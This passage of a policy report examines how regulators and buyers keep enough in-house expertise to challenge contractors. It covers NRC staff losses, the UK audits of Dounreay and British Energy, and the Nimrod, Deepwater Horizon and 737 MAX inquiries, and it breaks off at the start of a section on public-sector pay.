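A hiring freeze made recruitment difficult for much of this period. At a meeting in mid-2025, NRC officials said that every exception needed proof that the post was critical and approval from the agency's top manager or the Commission. By early June they had posted three vacancies, one of which covered senior inspectors at seven sites. The NRC has since used direct hiring powers and expanded its apprenticeship scheme. It placed 23 apprentices from the 2024 group and planned for 30 in 2026, when the scheme became annual. If all 30 stay, they will replace fewer than a sixth of the people who retired in 2025, and they will need years to gain comparable experience.

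Some of this was foreseeable. A third of the NRC's employees were already eligible to retire, double the government-wide average, according to FEDweek's summary of the Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities*. Hiring took 148 days on average. Even so, the inspector general judged the agency effective at retaining staff to address shortages of critical skills. That judgement may have been fair at the time, but retention measures such as flexible hours could do little to offset a change in federal policy.

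The totals do not show which skills the NRC lost. Crowell said that many of those who left were senior executives and subject matter experts, which is worrying but imprecise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the NRC had had difficulty hiring and retaining the staff needed to license advanced reactors. GAO had also recommended that the NRC measure whether its recruitment and retention incentives worked. That recommendation was still open after the NRC said in April 2025 that it expected to finish the work by September 2026.

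The NRC's new workforce planning system may help. It records employees' skills and qualifications, much the same information that the IAEA's gap analysis uses. The NRC expects the system to identify shortages quickly and help managers plan for retirements. It can show managers that the last expert in a field is about to retire, but the NRC would still have to find a replacement.

The agency was reorganising at the same time. Under changes due to begin in summer 2026, the office that oversees reactors would concentrate more on licensing, and technical training would move from the personnel office to the research office, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026). Putting trainers close to researchers seems sensible. The NRC said the reorganisation would speed up the safe deployment of nuclear technology, make its regional offices more consistent and comply with two of Trump's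 executive orders.

A smaller regulator could remain competent if the reforms removed enough unnecessary work, but the administration expected the workload to rise. In November 2025, an official said that the NRC would have to grow to handle applications for new reactors (*Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*, Washington Examiner, 2025). Experienced reviewers are also best able to tell which parts of a review are unnecessary.

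ONR can halt a licensee's reorganisation, but no safety regulator has that power over the NRC. Congress can refuse money or change the law, and auditors can publish criticism. But GAO reported in June 2026 that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified in May 2025, not all of which concerned staffing.

### What peer reviewers can see

A country can ask the IAEA to send experts from other countries' regulators to review its own regulator. On these missions, run under the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, the experts compare the regulator's arrangements with IAEA standards, including its staffing, training and use of outside support. The host first assesses itself, and the experts then study documents, interview staff and observe inspections. Because they do similar work at home, they are well placed to recognise a training programme that is documented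 but mostly not carried out.

Britain had a full mission in October 2019. The follow-up team had seven senior regulators from seven countries, three IAEA staff and an observer from Canada, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. It closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions from the 2019 mission, and added four recommendations and two suggestions. The mission covered several British regulatory bodies, so these totals do not apply to ONR alone. The IAEA (2024) report on the follow-up has separate sections on staff competence and on advisory bodies and support organisations.

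Closing so many findings is good evidence that the British regulators took the criticism seriously, but weaker evidence that their specialists would catch a serious error. A regulator can often satisfy a recommendation with a new policy or training plan, and reviewers can confirm that it exists. To test the software reviewer from the earlier example, the visiting team would have to examine the code and the safety case themselves, or give her a case with a known mistake and see whether she found it. A team of about ten can do this for very few posts. The visitors may also miss the same problems as their hosts, since regulators learn from the same international standards and often from each other.

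Peer reviewers concentrate on whether a regulator meets the standards, and may pay less attention to whether it asks for too much. Excessive demands were the main complaint of the nuclear regulation taskforce that the British government appointed in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton. Its final report, published that November, criticised the whole system, including the industry, as too complex and too risk-averse, and proposed a single commission to take the final decisions. This criticism is mostly about how regulators use their expertise, but competence includes knowing which questions to leave out. An inspector who is unsure whether a risk matters may ask for another analysis because it feels safer than deciding.

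Reviews are also limited by their timing, because a regulator could lose many of the staff behind a favourable review well before the reviewers return. More than four years passed between the British mission and its follow-up, while the NRC lost about a sixth of its staff in 16 months.

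## Audits of nuclear operators that cut or outsourced their experts

A national regulator can examine a company more closely than visiting peer reviewers can examine a regulator, because it has legal powers over the company and may have inspected it for years. In 1998 and 1999, Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR and was part of the Health and Safety Executive, audited operators that had lost experts and were relying more on contractors. Neither audit followed a major accident.

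### The argument over contractors in the 1990s

Most of Britain's nuclear operators had been state-owned bodies with large technical staffs. In 1996 the government privatised the newer power stations, and the companies that ran them continued the staff cuts they had begun before the sale. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which the government still funded, was also giving more of its work to contractors.

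In November 1996, an MP asked how many staff UKAEA's Dounreay site had lost in a year and which contractors were working there. Safety inspectors had served four improvement notices on the site since the start of 1995. A minister replied that staffing and contracts were operational matters for UKAEA, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament.

The regulator did not object to contractors in principle, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety Obligations* (August 1998). It recognised that contracting out could move knowledge from the licensee to an outsider, but thought this need not matter if the contractor specialised in nuclear work and had a long-term relationship with the licensee. The licensee still had to be skilled enough to judge the work. Like ONR today, the regulator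 set no minimum number of staff. It thought its existing powers were sufficient and that contractors had not yet caused major difficulties.

That document covered power stations. By the time it appeared, inspectors had already visited Dounreay, where UKAEA's main task was dismantling old reactors, and would soon publish a much less reassuring account.

### Dounreay

Dounreay, on Scotland's north coast, was once the centre of British research on fast-breeder reactors. In May 1998 a contractor's digger cut the power cable to its Fuel Cycle Area, where UKAEA processed nuclear material. The area lost power for 12 hours according to the trade magazine Business Insurance, and for 16 according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*.

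The government announced an audit on 15 May. Its terms of reference, printed in Hansard (1998), included "the effects of contractorisation" as well as reprocessing, waste and decommissioning. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency investigated for 19 days in June and published 143 recommendations in September.

The inspectors' main finding, according to The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*, was that four years of reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base" that UKAEA was poorly placed to decommission the site. Experienced staff had left, contractors had taken over much of the work, and responsibilities for safety had become unclear. The inspectors concluded that in many cases UKAEA had delegated so much that it no longer controlled its contractors' activities and could not understand what they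 meant for safety. It had therefore lost at least the abilities to supervise and evaluate the work, which ONR later included in its definition of an intelligent customer.

The inspectors also called the managers "self-referencing" because the managers had come to accept standards that the rest of the nuclear industry would have rejected. This probably made the decline harder to notice from inside.

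Some of the other problems are weaker evidence of lost expertise. For example, about 1,000 fuel elements remained in a reactor that had shut down in 1977. Some had jammed, and UKAEA had not developed a way to remove them. A shortage of engineers might explain this, but so might a shortage of money or neglect.

Laurence Williams, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, said the site was "currently safe" and its problems were chronic, not acute. UKAEA emphasised this in its reply, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but also accepted that it needed a "culture change". UKAEA published an action plan on 30 November 1998. Donald Dewar, the Scottish Secretary, called the plan an encouraging first step on a long journey. He had already ruled out any return to reprocessing until UKAEA dealt with the recommendations.

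### How long the rebuilding took

After nearly two years, the regulators had formally closed only nine of the 143 recommendations. But UKAEA had finished work on 20 more and submitted responses to another 51, according to edie's *HSE/SEPA satisfied with progress at Dounreay* and Nuclear Engineering International. It had also met its first recruitment targets but still had specialist vacancies.

The regulators had closed 89 recommendations by their 2001 progress report. Of the other 54, UKAEA put 27 into a multi-year programme, and the remaining 27 concerned long-term strategy. The regulators had closed the rest by April 2008, when a new company took over the site licence, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*. Some of the work was still unfinished at that point.

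UKAEA rebuilt its own workforce at Dounreay from 817 in 1998 to 1,158, according to its statement on the final progress report, *Dounreay Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement*. Annual spending rose by about half, to between £140 million and £150 million. More than half of that still went on contracts, and about 1,000 contractors were on the site at any one time.

Replacing lost experts probably takes more than three years, but less than ten. BBC News reported that when the regulators had closed the first 89 recommendations, Williams still said decommissioning would depend critically on recruiting enough qualified staff. Many of the last recommendations concerned waste and decommissioning projects that would take decades anyway, so the time it took to close them overstates how long it takes to replace experts.

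### How the inspectors audited British Energy

The privatised company British Energy owned two licensees, one with six power stations in England and the other with two in Scotland. Both were cutting staff under programmes called Vision 2000 and Route 21. In 1997 and early 1998, the Inspectorate examined their procedures for managing the cuts, asked for changes, and was satisfied that the procedures would leave enough staff if the companies applied them rigorously.

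The Inspectorate then began to notice that some safety reviews and technical advice were also poor, and that promised modifications were late. Inspectors dealt with each problem separately, but there were enough problems to suggest a common cause. When British Energy asked to merge the two licensees' technical teams from January 1999, the Inspectorate let the boards merge but refused to allow changes that mattered for safety until it had completed an audit.

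The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, filed the final audit report with the NRC while opposing the sale of a US reactor to a company half owned by British Energy. The main audit team had 11 nuclear inspectors, including its leader, and other specialists helped. The auditors visited the English company's technical centre in March 1999, the Scottish company's in April and some of the main contractors in May. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, including everybody at some levels, and checked what they heard against company documents. Because they also spoke to contractors, they could hear both the companies' and the contractors' accounts of who was directing the work.

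The earlier inspections had concentrated on the procedure for cutting staff. This time the inspectors looked at what the cuts had done.

### What they found

| | English company | Scottish company |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum skills to keep | Not defined | Partly defined, in a register of qualified people |
| Dependence on individuals | Several key fields had one expert | Some fields had one expert, and at least one had nobody |
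| Use of contractors | Included recently departed employees | Only contractors were qualified in some technical fields |
| Workload | Did not fall as expected | Planned work fell, but unplanned work exceeded forecasts |
| Written policy on using contractors | None | None |

The English company had planned on "doing less, with less", but its workload did not fall. It filled the gaps with contractors, some of them former employees who had just taken severance payments. The remaining engineers had to supervise the contractors on top of their own work. Some worked long hours without recording them, so the company did not know how much labour its work required. The inspectors expected the company to have a clear definition of the intelligent customer role, but only one manager had anything about it in writing.

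The company had also weakened its own safeguards. Its procedure set conditions to be met before an employee could leave, but in practice "provide a trained replacement" sometimes became "provide training", which the company could promise to do later. Some managers signed the forms after the employee had left. The Inspectorate had judged the procedure acceptable about a year earlier, but an inspector who read only the procedure would have missed these problems.

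In theory, the Scottish company had a better system. Its register listed the people qualified for each technical role, and it aimed to have two for each, at least one of them an employee. But the company had no consistent rule for removing people who had stopped practising a skill. Adding contractors also made the register's coverage look better without increasing the company's own expertise.

The audit report identifies groups of experts that were too small, but it has no staff totals for either company, so it cannot show what proportion of their experts left. The English company, for example, needed more people in structural assessment and had to recover its in-house expertise in radiation chemistry. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which was campaigning against British Energy, published a claim, based on a leaked draft, that the company wanted to shed another 300 people. That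 figure means little without a staff total to compare it with.

The inspectors also praised much of what they found. They considered the experienced staff uniformly competent, saw no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns, and heard that managers had delayed profitable work to finish safety projects. Some groups had become more efficient after the cuts. These positive findings make the criticism more credible and show that a company can employ good engineers who care about safety and still have too few of them.

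### The test of expertise

An appendix to the audit report contains a test for an intelligent customer: "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" The inspectors would then ask when the group had last done such work. They used this test because specialists forget important details without regular practice. It is stricter than ONR's present guidance, which does not require a licensee to be able to do the detailed analysis. The appendix is not entirely consistent, because it also accepts a team that cannot do the work but can specify it and lead the contractors.

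The test seems too demanding as a general rule, because some analyses are rare and specialised. It is more useful as a warning sign. If nobody in a group has done a type of analysis for ten years, the group may be unable to challenge someone else's, even if its members still have the right job titles.

The appendix also notes that professionals can usually recognise others from their own discipline. The audit therefore depended on the Inspectorate's own expertise. Nearly two-thirds of the staff in the Inspectorate's parent directorate had a degree and at least ten years' industry experience, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report* (2001), its second under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

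### What British Energy had to change

The inspectors made 103 recommendations, of which 65 were for the English company and 34 for the Scottish one. The other four concerned the merger and the companies' action plans. Both companies had to stop planned staff cuts until they could forecast their workload reliably and show that their procedures would protect safety. They also had to:

- define, record and staff the skills that a licensee needs;
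- write a policy on when and how to use contractors;
- find out why some staff were working so much overtime, and prevent excessive hours;
- prepare for the possibility that an important contractor might close or withdraw.

The inspectors told the English company to reconsider how it rewarded specialists, so that a technical career would remain attractive.

The proposed merger of the technical teams raised a legal difficulty because each licensee needed its own intelligent customer capability. An engineer employed by the English company would in effect be an outside adviser to the Scottish stations. The inspectors' simplest solution was to form a single licensee. This would make it clear who was responsible for acting on the engineer's advice, although it would not change what the engineer knew.

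The Health and Safety Executive reported in 2001 that British Energy had accepted the main findings and set up teams to carry out the recommendations. By then the company had defined the minimum range of skills it needed and assessed its staff against it, using an improved version of the Scottish register. British Energy contributed to that account, so the account is not independent evidence of whether the company's experts had become better at challenging contractors.

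### From the audits to a licence condition

The regulator added Licence Condition 36, on organisational change, to every nuclear site licence at the end of July 1999, and the condition's main requirements took effect in April 2000. Inspectors had finished visiting British Energy and its contractors in May 1999, but their report did not appear until 27 January 2000. The published report therefore cannot have prompted the condition, although the inspectors' findings could have.

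The Health and Safety Executive said it made the change because companies were reorganising faster and more extensively, and were increasingly resisting regulatory involvement that might delay their commercial plans. Until then, it had relied partly on voluntary agreements. The condition was probably connected to the two audits, but the regulator did not name either as a reason for it.

The regulator had become less confident. In August 1998 it wrote that safety standards had not fallen since privatisation, but the corresponding passage in its 2001 report omits that claim. The report also narrows the regulator's statement that contractors had caused no major difficulties, adding the words "at nuclear power stations".

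The new rules addressed a weakness that the inspectors had found at British Energy. A licensee writing its first baseline could not assume that its existing staffing was adequate. Otherwise, a company that had already cut too many staff could have judged later cuts against its depleted workforce.

Regulators can now examine a reorganisation as it happens. In August 2023, ONR gave the Dounreay site a green rating for its management of organisational change, around the time that the site joined another company, Magnox Ltd, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2023). Inspectors returned in May 2024 to examine how a new programme of changes affected safety, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2024). Companies sometimes cancel changes themselves. In 2023, safety fears led the board of Sellafield, a much larger nuclear site, to abandon a plan to cut its staff from 11,600 to 9,100, according to Dunton (2024),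 in *NAO*.

### Whether the cuts made accidents more likely

The inspectors judged that British Energy's problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of its stations. When newspapers reported on a leaked draft in 1999, the Inspectorate defended acting early by saying "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late", according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is a good reason to audit a company before it has an accident, but because the Inspectorate acted early, nobody can know how many accidents continuing the cuts would have caused.

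Smaller incidents might have helped to show whether the cuts affected safety. In December 1998, a storm cut the Scottish company's Hunterston B station off from the electricity grid twice in one day. Operators had not reset the automatic protection after the first failure, and a backup diesel generator had a fault. The reactors remained stable and there was no radiological harm. Investigators blamed poor procedures, a plant fault and operational weaknesses. They did not blame staff cuts, though a shortage of experienced people can contribute to poor procedures and operational weaknesses. The auditors told the company to review incidents that occurred during the cuts and establish whether lost knowledge had been a factor, which suggests that the auditors did not know.

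A digger driver hit a cable at Dounreay, which could also have happened on a well-run site. The incident is consistent with the finding that UKAEA had lost control of its contractors, but the evidence for that finding comes from the audit.

A better estimate would need data from comparable companies that had cut staff by different amounts, and a much longer record of incidents. In *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001) looked for lessons for American nuclear plants in British nuclear power and in the aviation and rail industries. But Bier thought it was too soon to tell how new commercial pressures would affect the plants' improving safety record, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

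Two audits also cannot show how often companies that use more contractors lose control of their work. The Inspectorate examined Dounreay after a series of incidents and British Energy after noticing a pattern of poor work. It was less likely to audit operators that had outsourced just as much without visible problems.

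## Accident inquiries in which buyers or regulators could not challenge the experts

Inspectors audited British Energy before any accident, whereas inquiries after three accidents outside the nuclear industry found that a government body had accepted safety claims it should have challenged. Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted such claims about a reconnaissance aircraft, the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) about an oil well, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the Boeing 737 MAX.

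A reviewer may fail to challenge a claim because she lacks the skill to see what is wrong, has no time to look, never received the information, or does not want to object. Better experts would make up for a lack of skill, and more experts would ease a lack of time. Both would help much less when a manufacturer withholds its test results or a manager sides with the manufacturer, so it matters which of these causes the investigators found.

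### Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The government later asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine how the Ministry of Defence had judged the aircraft safe. He published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

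A duct carrying very hot air ran through a compartment where fuel could collect. Engineers created this danger in three stages between about 1969 and 1989, and it then went unnoticed for years. The best chance to find it was the Nimrod safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

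| Organisation | Its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the hot duct, and hid the scale of this at handover meetings |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Commission and check the work, then decide what to do about the remaining risks | Failed to read the reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable" |
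| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Advise the project team on BAE's work | Signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

BAE knew the design best and knew how much of the analysis it had left unfinished. The project team, a buyer in the same sense as a nuclear licensee, had to decide whether to accept that analysis. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had failed to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage. It had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision.

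Very little engineering knowledge was needed to avoid the worst of these failures, because anyone who read the reports carefully could have asked why so many hazards were still open. BAE's lack of candour is a weak excuse for the project team, which did not study what BAE sent. QinetiQ's signature made the safety case look as though a second organisation had checked it, which shows a risk of relying on independent advisers.

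Skill probably mattered more afterwards, when the project team had to judge the open hazards itself. The team made a technical error when it called the duct hazard tolerable. But its leader, George Baber, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", according to Army Technology. If he could see this without a specialist's help, the team had the knowledge and failed to apply it. However, he said this after the crash, when the flaw was much easier to see.

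The team was also short of time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, describes a logistics organisation told to cut its costs by 20% while it supported wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Nimrods were about 30 years old and had to fly for longer than planned because their replacement was late. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a senior colleague, but did not excuse them.

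Reviewers had warned the ministry in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force. Officials dismissed their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The people working on the safety case also widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for three decades, and this probably left them with little motivation to examine the hazard list carefully.

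Haddon-Cave did find a wider loss of skill. In his chapter on personnel, which the British Armed Forces Federation quotes, he listed a decline in the ministry's ability to act as an intelligent customer and the undervaluing of engineers. He recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house. Eight years later, in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he told the nuclear industry that safety cases should be "home-grown" and criticised the routine outsourcing of them. The ministry set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

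BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and investigators had to rely on photographs and recording equipment. But the safety case was unfinished whatever started the fire. BAE's objection therefore applies much more to the claim that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft than to the criticism of the work.

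The cuts may have been only partly to blame. According to *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a web page by a critic of the inquiry, Haddon-Cave ignored evidence that the ministry's failings began before 1998. If the critic is right, reversing the later cuts would not have been enough to fix them. Either way, the project team seems mainly to have lacked the will to read and question the work, and lack of time made this worse.

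### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blast killed 11 workers and led to the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

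BP's engineers designed the well, Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal it, and Transocean ran the rig, Deepwater Horizon. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, reviewed BP's applications and could refuse them. The presidential commission on the spill found that neither MMS inspectors nor the senior officials above them had the experience or training to oversee deepwater drilling, according to ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms, says commission*.

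The clearest example is a permit that MMS granted four days before the blowout. BP had finished drilling and wanted to seal the well until the company was ready to produce oil from it. While a well is open, heavy drilling mud holds down the oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, which is much lighter, and sets a cement plug as an extra barrier. MMS rules normally required this plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, but BP asked to put it about 3,300 feet below the seabed.

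BP planned to remove the mud before setting the plug, and a deeper plug meant removing more of it. The cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas with much less weight above it. That cement had failed, but nobody on the rig realised.

An MMS official approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes. After talking to BP, he accepted that the company needed the extra depth to install another piece of equipment. He could approve an exception if it was at least as safe as the normal rule, but the Commission could not establish what, if anything, he had done to check this. It concluded that MMS had not given him the training or guidance to judge the procedure properly.

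A trained reviewer could have asked why BP wanted to remove the mud first. To ask that, she would have needed to understand what was holding the oil down at each step, but not to model the well herself. ONR expects about the same level of knowledge from a licensee's engineer who questions a contractor's calculation.

MMS had weak rules as well as poorly trained staff. Before replacing the mud, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flowed in. They misread the result, which was a major contributor to the blowout. The Commission pointed out that MMS did not require this test or explain how to do it, and that it had no detailed rules for testing the cement. A better-trained official could have asked for a test procedure, but would not have been on the rig to interpret the result.

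The agency had other gaps in its expertise. An Interior Department review board reported in September 2010 that almost half of the inspectors it surveyed thought they had received too little training. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The agency also struggled to recruit because oil companies offered much higher wages and bonuses. Applications for drilling permits in the Gulf rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, so the engineers who reviewed them were probably short of time too.

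Whether MMS wanted to be strict is less clear. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the Commission said the agency had a "built-in incentive" to promote the industry because it also collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling. The Commission blamed the oil industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting stronger rules and larger budgets. But it also thought MMS, even with money and political support for better rules, would have lacked staff with the expertise to enforce them.

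Another inquiry, by MMS's successor and the Coast Guard, gave BP most of the blame, according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (2011). That may well be right, since BP was in charge of the well, but a regulator has an interest in the answer. A report by two national scientific bodies also called for better training of regulators, according to ISHN's *Final report on Deepwater Horizon spill says more regulator training needed* (2011).

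An approval from a regulator that doesn't understand what it is approving can also do harm, because companies can use it in their defence. Transocean said after the accident that BP's final procedures had been "approved in advance by federal regulators", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. This was at least partly true, but the approval had not involved much checking.

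### Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. The software used readings from only one sensor at a time.

The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking on its behalf. American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate such work. The agency used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer, who reported directly to the FAA. Under a system it created in 2005, the manufacturer chooses and manages these people. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

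There is a reasonable case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators, accepted in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved.

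The panel that reviewed the certification of Boeing's 737 Max found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019).

Boeing had also changed the software during development. In an early version, MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and it worked only at high speed. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to lower speeds. Boeing did not update all the certification documents to match, and the documents never presented MCAS as one complete system. FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not see a full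 picture of how it worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

Much of the argument for the software's safety rested on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, and he judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), prepared by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

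The four-second figure resembles the pump's thirty-second figure. An expert at the FAA could have asked where the number came from and whether anyone had tested it. This might have brought the simulator result to light, but it might also have failed, because Boeing was not being open with the agency. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training airline pilots needed. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

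Some people at Boeing and the FAA had the relevant knowledge but could not influence decisions. The technical panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt such pressure. The committee's staff also described a dispute about whether fragments from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. FAA specialists wanted a design change, but their managers accepted Boeing's position. The dispute did not involve MCAS, but it shows that even where the FAA had its own experts, it could overrule them.

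After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. By then the FAA knew enough to be worried, so leaving the aircraft in service was mainly a failure of judgement or will.

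### What has changed since the MAX crashes

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a reform bill two weeks after publishing its report (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress passed a version of it that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers and give them FAA advisers. The law also bans managers from interfering with these employees and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

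One provision comes close to the intelligent customer principle. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical design feature before it delegates certain findings about that feature. Under this rule, someone at the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption, though the rule can't guarantee that this person would have known what to look for.

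Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to Boeing employees, but it has tried to make the FAA better at supervising them. Practice has changed less steadily. In February 2024, an expert panel required by law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but had not eliminated those opportunities. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025.

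### How far to trust accident inquiries

Investigators study organisations that have had accidents, and rarely compare them with similar ones that have not. Haddon-Cave found the same weaknesses in many of the ministry's other safety cases, most of which presumably did not end in disaster. MMS approved thousands of permits with the same engineers and training. European and Canadian regulators also accepted the MAX, although they relied heavily on the FAA's work. An inquiry can show how a poor review let a particular error through, but not how often poor reviews cause accidents or how many accidents a better-staffed regulator would prevent.

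The missed question also looks more obvious in hindsight. The hot duct was hazard number 73 on BAE's list, and before the crash a busy reader had no particular reason to stop there. The Commission did not say how long MMS usually took over such requests, so it is hard to judge whether the 90-minute approval was careless.

One way to correct for this is to ask whether someone could have raised the question with the information available at the time. Much of the criticism passes this test. BAE had marked the Nimrod hazards as open, and BP was asking for an exception to a written rule. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It is harder to blame FAA engineers for not asking about software changes they did not know Boeing had made.

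Incompetence and deference can look the same in the records, since both end in a signed approval. The best evidence of deference is an expert's objection that a manager overruled, as in the dispute over the rudder cables. When nobody objected, there is less evidence. The MMS official may have been unable to see the danger, or he may have worked in an office where people did not delay BP. The Commission's account of his training makes the first explanation more likely, but the second remains possible because his agency had an interest in drilling revenue.

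Investigators may also have their own loyalties. The FAA set up the technical panel that criticised it, while the House report came from one party's staff. Haddon-Cave worked on ministry premises with some ministry staff and had no statutory powers. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that Haddon-Cave's conclusions and willingness to name people left no doubt about the Review's independence. An inquiry's criticism is usually more credible when it is aimed at the body that set the inquiry up, which counts in favour of both Haddon-Cave and the technical panel.

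Deepwater Horizon supports the principle most strongly. The MMS official knew what BP wanted to do, had a rule that applied and could have refused, but he seems to have lacked the knowledge to judge BP's explanation. The evidence is weaker on causation, because the cement or the misread test might have led to a blowout even with a shallower plug.

The 737 MAX case gives the intelligent customer principle more limited support. The FAA assigned too few specialists, and they understood too little about the software, but Boeing also withheld information that even excellent specialists would have needed. More expertise would have improved the FAA's chances of finding the problem, perhaps by a lot, but Boeing would still have been unlikely to cooperate.

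Of the three cases, Nimrod is the weakest evidence that buyers need more expertise, although it is the only one in which the investigator used the term "intelligent customer" for the body that failed. The project team's clearest failure was signing off reports it had not read carefully. The case does show that employing engineers is of little use if nobody gives them time to check the work or expects them to.

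## Studies of pay and turnover, and the pay gap in AI

The Minerals Management Service struggled to recruit engineers partly because oil companies paid much more, and government AI institutes face the same competition from AI developers. Economists have studied whether higher public pay attracts better applicants, which staff leave regulators, and whether staff who hope to work in the industry treat it leniently. Most of this research concerns American financial regulators, and none of it measures how well staff review safety cases.

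### Whether higher pay attracts better applicants

The best evidence on recruitment comes from Mexico, where in 2011 the government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. They chose at random which of 106 recruitment sites would advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500) and which would advertise 3,750. The sites drew 2,254 applicants, who sat a three-hour exam on intelligence, personality and motivation. Because wages were assigned at random, they probably explain most of the difference between the two groups of applicants. The table gives the results from *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments.

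| Outcome | Effect of the higher wage |
|---|---|
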